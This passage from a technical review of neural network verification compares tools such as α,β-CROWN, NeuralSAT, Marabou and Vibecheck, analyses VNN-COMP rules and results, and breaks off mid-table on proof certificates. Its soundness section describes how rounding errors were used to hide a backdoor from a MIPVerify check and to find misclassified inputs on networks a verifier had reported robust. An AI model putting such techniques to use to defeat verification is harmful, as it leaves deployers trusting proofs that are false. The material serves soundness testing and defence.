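| Set | Most that could hold | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with MIP cuts | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 29 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | 95 | 70 | 69 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 168 | 119 | 119 | 125 |
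| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 157 | 135 | 134 | 140 |

Cuts from the MIP solver supplied nearly all of the gain on the small oval22 networks but none on the large networks, where BICCOS still improved modestly on β-CROWN. In the 2024 sets, β-CROWN failed to prove 49 CIFAR-100 properties and 22 TinyImageNet properties that might have held. BICCOS reduced these numbers by six and five, respectively.

The extra trees seem to help. On one CIFAR-10 network trained on attacks, BICCOS with multiple trees proved 54.5% of the images robust, compared with 49% for GCP-CROWN and 47.5% for β-CROWN. An attack showed that at most 65% could be robust. BICCOS also turns on MIP cuts automatically for small networks where they seem worthwhile, so some of its best results don't come from learned cuts alone.

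### NeuralSAT and Marabou

NeuralSAT takes the SMT approach. As in Planet, a SAT solver chooses ReLU phases and learns a clause from every dead end, but the theory solver is different. It computes an abstraction of the network, a set of bounds covering everything the network can do under the chosen phases, and reports a conflict if no counterexample fits within those bounds. NeuralSAT runs on a GPU and uses Gurobi when it needs to solve an LP. Many rival tools need tuning for each benchmark, but NeuralSAT's developers say it does not, in their description published in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

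The evidence for clause learning is now broader than it was for Planet, but each experiment measures something different. Duong and colleagues tested restarts in NeuralSAT, and Elsaleh and colleagues tested the reuse of conflicts between related queries in Marabou. The BICCOS results on large networks come closest to a test of learned clauses within a single search, though they also include the effect of the extra trees. All three show real gains, but these are much smaller than the gains from replacing LPs or, on small networks, from adding a MIP solver's cuts.

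Marabou has kept more of its predecessor's design, including its own simplex engine, and has performed poorly on large image classifiers. It proved 5 of the 30 properties in the oval21 set in 2021, and Zhou and colleagues report that it proved none in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets of 2024. Marabou did not enter the 2025 or 2026 competition, so there are no competition results for its current version from those years.

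### Shrinking subproblems without a split

Clip-and-Verify, added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, uses CROWN's linear bounds to remove parts of a subproblem where the property is already known to hold. Suppose the property is y > 0, x ranges from 0 to 1, and the verifier has shown that y ≥ x − 0.3. This bound doesn't prove the property over the whole range, but any counterexample must have x ≤ 0.3, so the verifier can discard 70% of the range without splitting. It can then compute tighter intermediate bounds over the smaller region, whereas β-CROWN mostly left these bounds at their original values.

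The method works with both input splits and ReLU splits. In their summary in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers say the method more than halved both the problem size and the total running time on networks that serve as Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system will settle at its target. The developers chose this single application, and their summary doesn't include results for image classifiers.

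Other tools are no longer limited to one kind of split. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and ReLUs at the same time. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

### Do the three labels still describe separate tools?

The table lists what five current verifiers use from each of the older families. It is based on the descriptions Ladner and colleagues published and, for Marabou, on its developers' papers.

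| Tool | Main source of bounds | Use of an LP or MIP solver | Learned clauses or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation on a GPU | MIP for small networks, and cuts | Yes, as BICCOS cuts |
| NeuralSAT | Abstraction on a GPU | LPs | Yes, in a SAT solver |
| Marabou | Simplex, its own or Gurobi's | Can pass on the whole problem | Yes, in an extension |
| Bright | Bound propagation on a GPU | MIP for some subproblems | None described |
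| Vibecheck | Bound propagation and geometric sets | MIP | None described |

Bright, from the University of Kent, lets users set the conditions for passing a subproblem to a MIP solver. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It combines techniques from most of the earlier tools, including α-CROWN-style slope optimisation, with a new GPU search.

All five tools use branch-and-bound, so the term no longer distinguishes them. "SMT" still describes where the search procedures in NeuralSAT and Marabou came from, but α,β-CROWN now learns from closed subproblems too. "MIP" now names a component of most of these tools. It describes a whole method only for networks small enough for a general solver to finish the search, and even then the solver performs best with bounds computed on a GPU.

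## What do the annual competitions show about the three approaches?

Since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has tested verifiers of every kind on the same networks and properties each year. In the first direct comparisons, researchers ran their rivals' tools, but in VNN-COMP each team prepares its own entry. The results therefore show what current programs can do when their developers prepare them, but are weaker evidence about the underlying algorithms.

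### The rules

A benchmark is a set of related instances. Its proposer sets the time limit for each instance, with a nominal total of six hours for the set. In 2026 the average limit per instance ranged from 20 seconds on a benchmark of sentence classifiers to an hour on the Collins Aerospace benchmark, which has six instances.

Each team chooses one of three cloud machines that cost about the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, another has 32 and a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the third has 8 and a GPU with 16 GB. The organisers then run every tool.

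A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. The tool with the most points on a benchmark receives a score of 100, the others receive scores in proportion, and the final score is the sum over all benchmarks. Each instance in a small benchmark therefore counts for more. In 2026, each of the 12 instances about safety certificates for controllers was worth 8.3 points in the final score to a tool that solved it, 90 times as much as one of the 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers.

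The scoring rules once rewarded proofs more heavily than they do now. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes rules that gave only 1 point for a violation that a simple attack could find, and a bonus to the two fastest tools. Every violation now earns the full 10 points, although tools differ much less in finding violations than in proving properties. In the 2026 regular track, n2v found 1,045 violations and α,β-CROWN found 1,182, but n2v proved only 632 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982.

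### Placings since 2020

The first competition did not rank the tools. Eight teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had between 4 and 40 processors, so their times were not comparable. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the placings below for 2021 and 2022, and *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) gives those for 2024. The number of ranked tools is in brackets.

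| Tool | Main approach | 2021 (12) | 2022 (11) | 2024 (8) | 2025 (7) | 2026 (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation on a GPU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VeriNet | Symbolic bounds and LPs | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |
| ERAN | Relaxations and a partial MIP | 3 (tied) | – | – | – | – |
| OVAL | Branch-and-bound on a GPU | 3 (tied) | – | – | – | – |
| MN-BaB | Branch-and-bound on a GPU | – | 2 | – | – | – |
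| Marabou | SMT | 5 | 7 | 3 | – | – |
| NeuralSAT | SMT with a GPU | – | – | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes and branch-and-bound | – | – | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| nnenum | Geometric sets and LPs | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Vibecheck | Mixed, on a GPU | – | – | – | – | 2 |

α,β-CROWN won in all five of these years. Tools that depend mainly on a MIP solver disappeared from the top early. MIPVerify entered only the unranked first competition. ERAN's group at ETH Zurich entered MN-BaB in 2022, which searches by branch-and-bound and adds constraints that link several ReLUs.

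The SMT tools' rankings show no steady trend. Marabou was seventh in 2022 and third in 2024, and was not ranked after that. NeuralSAT came last in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, though some tool descriptions carry over from one year to the next, so the listing may be out of date. If it is correct, NeuralSAT fell two places because the benchmarks and its rivals changed. Among those rivals, Vibecheck was new, and PyRAT had moved from a CPU-only machine to one with a GPU.

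These placings can't be used to rank the three approaches, because the entries combine them. In 2021, the Marabou entry solved a MIP encoding with Gurobi on some of its processors and ran Marabou's own search on the rest, so its fifth place partly reflects how MIP performed. The α,β-CROWN entry needed Gurobi for four of that year's benchmarks.

After three years of the competition, Brix and colleagues concluded that successful tools use accelerators such as GPUs to handle tight LP and MIP encodings. The top three tools in 2022 all chose a GPU machine. In 2024, however, PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum and NNV took second to fifth place on the machine with 64 processors and no GPU, ahead of three tools that had a GPU. In 2026 the top eight all chose a GPU machine, though NNV used the GPU for only one of its methods.

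### How close was the 2026 result?

The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks, so a perfect score was 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the first seven tools:

| Place | Tool | Score | Benchmarks with a result | Instances solved (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 24 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 24 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 24 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 22 | 2,637 |
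| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 19 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 13 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 11 | 2,048 |

Vibecheck, written largely with Claude Code, finished within 3% of a tool that had been winning since 2021. Because Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, the result suggests that a new team can now reproduce most of what the best verifier does.

More than half of α,β-CROWN's 65-point lead came from one benchmark of 45 traffic-sign instances. Those networks use sign functions, which jump between −1 and 1, instead of ReLUs. On the 16 of 24 benchmarks that consist entirely of piecewise-linear networks, α,β-CROWN (1,582 points) and Vibecheck (1,573) were almost level and well ahead of the other tools, including PyRAT (1,262) and NeuralSAT (1,184).

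NeuralSAT finished fourth, behind PyRAT, because penalties for wrong answers reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks. It would have finished third if those answers had been timeouts.

A tool's score also depends on which other tools enter. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and received 61.5 points. Without ACT, which finished tenth overall, α,β-CROWN would have received 100 points for the same 123 proofs.

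### Which benchmarks still separate the tools?

Each cell below gives the number of properties proved, then the number refuted. SuperSimple, which does no branching, is a baseline. A dash means the tool has no result on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 44 | 54 + 38 |
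| tllverifybench | 32 | 20 + 12 | 20 + 12 | 20 + 12 | 20 + 12 | – |
| sat_relu | 100 | 50 + 50 | 50 + 50 | 39 + 50 | 50 + 50 | 31 + 34 |
| relusplitter | 120 | 96 + 24 | 96 + 24 | 70 + 24 | 84 + 24 | 28 + 24 |
| lsnc_relu | 80 | 68 + 12 | 68 + 12 | 0 + 8 | – | – |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 + 38 | 139 + 39 | 75 + 35 | 100 + 36 | 0 + 35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 + 33 | 125 + 33 | 88 + 31 | 104 + 33 | 0 + 33 |
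| Certified training | 60 | 27 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 6 + 10 | 16 + 4 | 0 + 11 |

ACAS Xu no longer separates the best tools. Three of them solved every instance, and CORA solved all but two. PyRAT proved the first property on each of the 45 networks in less than 3 seconds, not counting startup. Reluplex had averaged about 2 hours 40 minutes on the networks where it finished.

The tllverifybench networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so splitting the input box is practical. Five tools solved all 32 instances, and CORA and Bright each solved 31.

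Each sat_relu instance is a random 3-SAT formula with up to 100 variables, encoded as a ReLU network with one hidden layer, much like the networks in the NP-hardness proofs. NeuralSAT, which includes a SAT solver, solved all 100 instances, but so did α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that SMT has an advantage at this size, even on logical formulas, where a SAT solver might be expected to help. The satisfiable half was easy for attacks, since n2v and NNV found all 50 counterexamples without proving any of the other 50 properties.

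The tools' results differed widely on the relusplitter benchmark, which adds unstable ReLUs to networks from ACAS Xu and other older benchmarks. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances. Seven tools found all 24 violations, but the number of properties they proved ranged from 9 to 96. NeuralSAT, which comes from the same university group as the benchmark, proved 84.

Network size is again a poor guide to difficulty. The network in lsnc_relu has only 275 parameters and six inputs, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only tools to prove any of the benchmark's 68 true properties. These properties concern the stability of a controlled quadrotor, an application the α,β-CROWN team had worked on before proposing the benchmark.

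On CIFAR-100, the best tool solved 80% of the instances, with a limit of 100 seconds each. The top four tools each found 31 to 33 violations, so they differed almost entirely in how many properties they proved. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 167 properties not known to be false. On the 2024 version of the benchmark, BICCOS proved 125 of 168. The images may differ, but the similar results suggest that progress on these networks has been slow.

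The hardest set in the table comes from networks trained to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN solved 63.3% of the instances, Vibecheck 55.0% and NeuralSAT 33.3%. These percentages are low partly by design. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, first ran α,β-CROWN on the full test sets with a limit of 1,000 seconds. For each of six networks, he then drew two instances that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. α,β-CROWN had already timed out on 18 of the 60 instances, and the competition allowed an average of only 360 seconds per instance.

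### What undecided checks cost

The full test sets show what timeouts mean for someone who wants to certify a classifier. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. An image on which the verifier times out doesn't count, even if the network is in fact robust there. Counting all the undecided images as robust gives the highest possible value. The table applies this to Kaulen's six networks, with 10,000 checks each:

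| Images and largest pixel change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
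| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In the first pair, the wide network has so many undecided images that it could be the more robust of the two, although the standard network seems more robust by almost 6 percentage points. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so the verifier has not established which network is more robust in any of them. A researcher who chose between training methods by certified accuracy might just be choosing the network that is easier to verify.

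The 2,994 undecided checks used about 35 days of computing time. A verifier that recognised hopeless cases early could save much of this, but the competition does not reward doing so. Brix and colleagues point out that, because each instance has its own time limit, the best strategy is always to continue until time runs out. They suggest a single time limit for each benchmark, which would make it worthwhile to abandon some instances and use the time on others.

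### Participation, tuning and the choice of problems

A tool gets no points for a benchmark it doesn't support. Bright, which supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, had results on 11 benchmarks and finished seventh. On those 11, it scored 1,000 points, compared with 995 for PyRAT and 948 for NeuralSAT, which finished third and fourth overall, so its low place reflects the networks it doesn't support. Supporting many kinds of network helps users, but it has little to do with whether bound propagation is better than SMT or MIP.

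Developers may also tune their tools for each benchmark. They receive sample instances in advance, and the organisers draw new ones for the final run. Many verifiers have several search modes and dozens of settings, and in 2022 some teams chose settings for individual networks. NeuralSAT's developers say they do no such tuning, so its gap to α,β-CROWN may partly reflect how much work each team put into tuning.

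Machines of equal price suit some designs better than others. In 2021 the GPU machine had 8 virtual processors and the alternative had 48. ERAN needed both a strong GPU and strong processors, and its developers reported that one slowed the other on the GPU machine. MIP solvers run mainly on ordinary processors, so a team that wanted to combine one with bounds computed on a GPU had to use 8 processors instead of 48. In 2022 the organisers added a GPU machine with 32 processors, which makes this combination more practical.

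Entrants also help choose the problems. In 2026 the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For these two, the team removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. As a result, SuperSimple, whose proofs come from CROWN and α-CROWN, proved nothing on either.

Such filtering keeps easy instances from filling the benchmark, but it magnifies differences between tools. Suppose CROWN can prove 800 of 1,000 properties, one stronger tool can prove those 800 and 150 more, and another can prove the same 800 and 100 more. The two stronger tools would score 95% and 90% on the full set, but 75% and 50% on the 200 properties left after filtering. A result of 80% on the CIFAR-100 benchmark therefore doesn't mean verifiers can settle only 80% of CIFAR-100 images.

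The seven benchmarks its own team proposed did not help α,β-CROWN beat Vibecheck, which scored slightly more on them (646 points to 644). α,β-CROWN gained its lead on the other 17, where it always had or shared the highest score. PyRAT and NeuralSAT did much worse on the seven, averaging 54 and 50 points, than on the others, where they averaged 84 and 81. The seven may be harder, or they may suit tools that work like α,β-CROWN, but it is impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right.

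### Do the leading tools solve the same instances?

A tool can rank low by total score but still solve instances that no other tool can. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, looked for such cases with eight complete verifiers and 79 image classifiers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. Each network had 100 robustness properties, and in the main test every pixel could change by up to 0.012. The time limit was one hour per property. Five of the verifiers each ran on a single processor core with 3 GB of memory, and the other three ran on GPUs.

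König used every tool with its default settings, as a non-expert would. The study includes Marabou as Reluplex's successor but has no dedicated MIP verifier, because the software König used to run most of the tools did not support robustness checks with MIPVerify.

Two measures show how much each tool adds to the others. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that would go unsolved if it were removed from the group. Its Shapley value is the number of new instances it solves when the tools are added one at a time to an empty group, averaged over every possible order. Suppose tools A and B solve the same 100 instances and tool C solves 10 different ones. The marginal contributions of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 10, because A and B can replace each other. Their Shapley values are 50, 50 and 10, because A and B split the credit for the 100 instances.

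The table shows the results for ReLU networks without max-pooling, with 2,500 properties for each image set. Each cell gives the number of properties solved, the marginal contribution and the Shapley value. König calculated the last two separately for the processor and GPU groups.

| Tool | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | Processor | 1,799; 16; 618 | 841; 31; 330 |
| nnenum | Processor | 1,754; 18; 600 | 76; 8; 28 |
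| Marabou | Processor | 1,001; 20; 312 | 400; 0; 117 |
| Neurify | Processor | 871; 26; 265 | 915; 119; 411 |
| BaBSB | Processor | 358; 23; 118 | 307; 0; 86 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247; 0; 966 | 1,828; 7; 693 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103; 18; 903 | 1,639; 20; 604 |
| BaDNB (part of OVAL) | GPU | 1,188; 8; 440 | 2,332; 250; 1,066 |

On MNIST, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances, but at least one of the other two GPU tools also solved each of them. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB solved 504 more instances than α,β-CROWN, and it solved 250 that neither of the other GPU tools could. BaBSB, which had won the first comparison on ACAS Xu, was the weakest CPU tool on MNIST. This is consistent with its branching rule being slow on networks with many inputs.

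König concludes that no single algorithm represents the state of the art, because the leading tools complement one another. The results support this more clearly for the programs than for the algorithms, because many failures were software errors rather than timeouts. Neurify could not read images stored with three dimensions, which accounts for most of its MNIST failures. BaDNB did not support many of the MNIST networks, and α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB stopped with mostly unexplained errors on some of the CIFAR-10 networks. Some of BaDNB's 250 unique successes may therefore be instances on which other tools crashed.

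The practical gain from combining tools was also modest. VeriNet and nnenum, given half an hour each, together solved 1,817 MNIST instances, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone in an hour. On CIFAR-10, splitting the hour between Neurify and VeriNet raised the total from 915 to 963.

König then compared the two groups at equal cost. Renting a GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much as renting a small processor-only one, so König gave the GPU tools about 77 seconds per property instead of an hour. α,β-CROWN solved most of its instances quickly, so the shorter limit only reduced its MNIST total from 2,247 to 2,245. The GPU tools remained the best value in many categories.

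Marabou was the main exception. König repeated the tests with nine limits on the pixel change, from 0.004 to 0.04. On the MNIST ReLU networks, Marabou solved only half as many instances as α,β-CROWN at equal cost, but it solved 44% of the instances that only one of the eight tools solved. That share rose to 61% when König counted only properties reported to hold. No other tool confirmed those answers, so they depend on Marabou being correct. Marabou also did better relative to the other CPU-based tools as the allowed change grew.

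König's analysis of the 2022 competition gives a similar result for Marabou but a different one for the GPU tools. α,β-CROWN, which placed first, solved nearly everything that the other GPU tools solved. Among convolutional and residual networks, it solved 312 instances, including 15 that no other complete tool solved. Marabou, seventh overall, solved only 122, but these included 36 that no other tool solved.

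König thinks the GPU tools overlapped more in the competition mainly because it tested robustness on only 17 networks instead of 79. Preparation could also explain the difference, because developers in the competition had adapted their tools to the benchmarks and could fix crashes beforehand, while König ran the tools without this preparation. Running the tuned versions on all 79 networks would show which explanation matters more.

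## How far can a verifier's answer be trusted?

In König's study, Marabou reported many proofs that no other tool confirmed. A reported violation comes with a counterexample that can be checked, but a report that a property holds comes with nothing to check unless the tool also writes out its proof.

A complete verifier is guaranteed never to err only if its arithmetic is exact. Almost all current verifiers use floating-point numbers, which keep about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double, and their solvers count a constraint as satisfied even when it holds only approximately. Programming mistakes also cause errors, including some of the worst failures on record.

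### A switch that is almost off

A MIP solver accepts a value for an integer variable if it is within a small tolerance of a whole number. Gurobi's default tolerance is 0.00001. In the big-M encoding, a binary variable p records whether a ReLU is active, and the inequality h ≤ u·p should force the ReLU's output h to zero when p is 0. If u is 10,000 and the solver sets p to 0.00001, it treats p as 0, but h can be as large as 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1.

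The toy network shows how this can produce a wrong answer. Suppose both ReLUs use a constant of 10,000 and the input is (2, 2), where a = 4, b = 0 and y = −4. The solver counts a switch at 0.00001 as off, which lets b rise to 0.1, and a switch at 0.99999 as on, which lets a rise to 4.1. It then finds y = −4.2 and reports the true claim y > −4.1 as violated. Running the network on (2, 2) gives y = −4, which reveals the mistake.

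This can't happen with the correct constant of 4, because the relaxation proves y ≥ −4 for every value of the switches. Tight bounds therefore make a MIP verifier more accurate as well as faster.

In the first direct comparison, Bunel and colleagues got spurious counterexamples on the CollisionDetection problems from both BlackBox and MIP encodings set up to find any solution that violated the property. For the big-M encoding, minimising the output instead removed them, probably because a search for any solution can stop at a point that counts as a violation only because of the solver's tolerance. Reluplex wrongly reported violations on TwinStream, where every property holds by construction.

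These errors waste time but do little other harm, provided that somebody runs the counterexample through the network.

### False proofs

The opposite error, reporting that a property holds when it doesn't, is worse because a user may then deploy the network. Rounding can cause this error by making an intermediate bound slightly too narrow or a big-M constant too small, either of which excludes some real inputs. It can also put a final bound just above zero when the exact value is just below.

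*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) used rounding errors to hide a backdoor that MIPVerify missed. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the 1 disappears in the first addition. A network with weights of very different sizes can therefore behave differently from the function that the verifier analyses. Slightly perturbing the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected that others were possible.

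That attack needs control over the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked ordinary trained networks by choosing only the images. They used MIPVerify with Gurobi and proceeded in three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify still reports the network as robust there, but reports a violation after a further change in brightness of less than 0.0000001.
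2. Ask the verifier for the allowed input that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel to small patches of that input, keeping those that bring the network closer to a mistake, for up to 1,000 rounds.

The last step works because rounding errors vary irregularly with the input. The scores fluctuated even when a tiny change to the input left every ReLU in the same phase, so the network's nonlinearity could not have caused the fluctuation.

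The errors also depend on the software that runs the network. Jia and Rinard tested five ways of computing the convolutional layers, all available in PyTorch, on 32 images from each of two datasets. For each of the 320 combinations, they looked for an allowed input that the network misclassified even though MIPVerify had reported robustness.

| Convolution method | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
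|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The researchers succeeded in 82 cases, 32 of them with the Winograd method, a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors. They had moved every image to the edge of what the verifier would accept, so the total is not an error rate for ordinary benchmarks. It does show that a proof can fail for a network nobody has tampered with.

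Looser bounds give some protection against rounding errors. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove properties with almost no margin. This protection doesn't extend to malicious networks. Jia and Rinard built one with a ReLU that sits right at its threshold and never activates in exact arithmetic. CROWN verified the network as robust, but rounding errors activated the ReLU in all five implementations.

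Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger region than the one claimed, such as proving robustness at 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999, does not guarantee robustness. Nobody has shown that the numerical error stays below such a margin, and an attacker can magnify it by scaling the network's scores.

### Planting counterexamples

Ordinary benchmarks rarely expose false proofs, because nobody knows the right answer to the hardest instances. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark on which no participant had found a violation. The organisers later found that these results were unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

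In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain known counterexamples that attacks can't find. Each network learned random labels for 20 synthetic inputs. For ten of these inputs, the researchers chose a nearby point in advance and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while also training the network to resist attacks everywhere else.

The two aims conflict because defending against one attack can undo the defence against earlier ones. The researchers therefore trained on up to 300 recent attacks per input at once. When they used only the latest attack, they obtained no hidden counterexamples in the four settings they tested. After training, they discarded every planted point for which a much stronger attack (1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each) or a second set of attacks found a counterexample in the surrounding region.

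The 26 networks contained 206 hidden counterexamples. The researchers ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou on them with a limit of 100 seconds. Every proof the verifiers reported was false, because a counterexample existed.

| Type of network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, convolutional or fully connected | 137 | None |
| ReLU with average pooling | 20 | α,β-CROWN: 10 with ReLU splits, 7 with input splits; NeuralSAT: 10 and 4 |
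| Tanh | 18 | Marabou (2023): 10 |
| Sigmoid | 11 | None |
| Vision transformer | 20 | Marabou (2023): 19 |

The pooling errors came from one bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use to compute bounds. Until its developers fixed the bug, the library returned wrong bounds without warning when neighbouring pooling windows overlapped or had gaps between them. Agreement between two tools is therefore weaker evidence if they share code, even when one comes from the SMT tradition and the other from bound propagation. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, but its developers suspect its interaction with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine.

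The absence of wrong answers on plain ReLU networks is encouraging but limited evidence. α,β-CROWN with ReLU splits proved only 17.5% to 55% of the instances without a planted counterexample there, so it probably timed out on many of the others without giving an answer that could be wrong.

The researchers also deliberately introduced errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large an error must be before SoundnessBench detects it. When they shrank the tools' input and intermediate bounds, the first false proof appeared only at a reduction of 26% to 50%, depending on the network. When they instead made the tools discard random subproblems, a false proof appeared only after 38% to 45% of them were discarded. SoundnessBench can therefore catch a serious bug, but it would almost certainly miss a rounding error in the seventh digit.

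### How the competition checks a counterexample

Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by less than a fixed tolerance. Under such a rule, two contradictory answers can both be correct. For example, the toy network's minimum is −4, so the claim y > −4.0001 is true. But if a tolerance lets each input reach 2.0001, the network can return −4.0002, which violates the claim.

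Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must satisfy the input constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignore any output values the tool supplied. If the resulting output breaks the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct and can prove that another tool's answer was wrong. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the counterexample can't count against a tool that reported a proof.

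Scoring remains ambiguous when an input almost violates a claim. For example, the claim y > −4.00005 is true, but the input (2, 2) gives −4, which is only 0.00005 from a violation. A tool would receive full points whether it reported a violation or a proof. The organisers accept this because even their reference run rounds its numbers, so it can't settle cases this close to the boundary.

### Where the wrong answers came from

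The 2026 report counts answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The totals mean little without the benchmarks behind them.

| Tool | Count | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 different ones |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 safeNLP (sentence classifiers), 8 SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 safeNLP, 2 malware detection, 1 ACAS Xu, 1 controller safety certificates |
| SuperSimple | 14 | sat_relu |
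| ACT | 10 | 7 distribution shift, 3 ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | sat_relu |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's total is almost useless for judging its proofs. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, and none of the violations Agate reported counted as correct.

The safeNLP errors may have a similar explanation. They occur on instances where the property is violated, so each was either a false proof or an invalid counterexample, and the report does not distinguish the two. The networks have only 128 ReLUs, and SuperSimple's gradient attack found a counterexample to each of the 662 violated properties. NeuralSAT and nnenum work very differently but lost points on several of the same instances. One possible cause is the new exact input check, which would reject a counterexample that rounding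 had pushed just outside the input box.

NeuralSAT's 94 errors are not evidence that SMT methods are less sound than branch-and-bound. Of these, 86 come from one benchmark, and NeuralSAT had no errors on 20 of the 22 benchmarks where it had results. The eight errors on SoundnessBench are more worrying because that benchmark is designed to provoke false proofs, but they too could be invalid counterexamples, as could α,β-CROWN's single error.

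According to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance in the 2025 edition of SoundnessBench was violated, so developers who knew this could have avoided mistakes by having their tools never report a proof. The 2026 edition also contains properties that appear to hold, since five tools each proved 14 of its 60 instances.

A low count doesn't show that a tool is sound, either. The competition's tables can list a property as "proved" when no proof exists. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer states that its "holds" results are unsound. The competition nevertheless credited it with 204 proved properties, including 115 on ACAS Xu, and penalised it only twice. NNV and n2v also include a method for larger networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

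The scoring can even reward a guess. A wrong answer cancels only 15 correct ones, so guessing "holds" raises a tool's expected score whenever the chance that any tool finds a valid counterexample is below one in 16. That chance was small for ACT's 200 reported proofs on vision transformers, because the benchmark excluded most instances with known counterexamples. ACT may be right on all 200, but the competition can't confirm it. The case resembles Marabou's in 2023.

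### Proofs that another program can check

A more reliable approach is for the verifier to write a certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check. When a set of linear constraints has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction, and the certificate is the list of weights, or multipliers.

On the toy network, Planet proves y > −5 by adding the triangles' sloping limits on a and b. This gives a + b ≤ 4, but a counterexample would need a + b ≥ 5. The certificate is the pair of multipliers 1 and 1, one for each limit. The checker can repeat the addition in exact fractions, so it doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers or whether it rounded.

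A search with splits needs a contradiction for every closed branch, and the certificate must also justify any intermediate bounds that the relaxation used. What else it contains depends on the method:

| Method | Contents of the certificate | Work for the checker |
|---|---|---|
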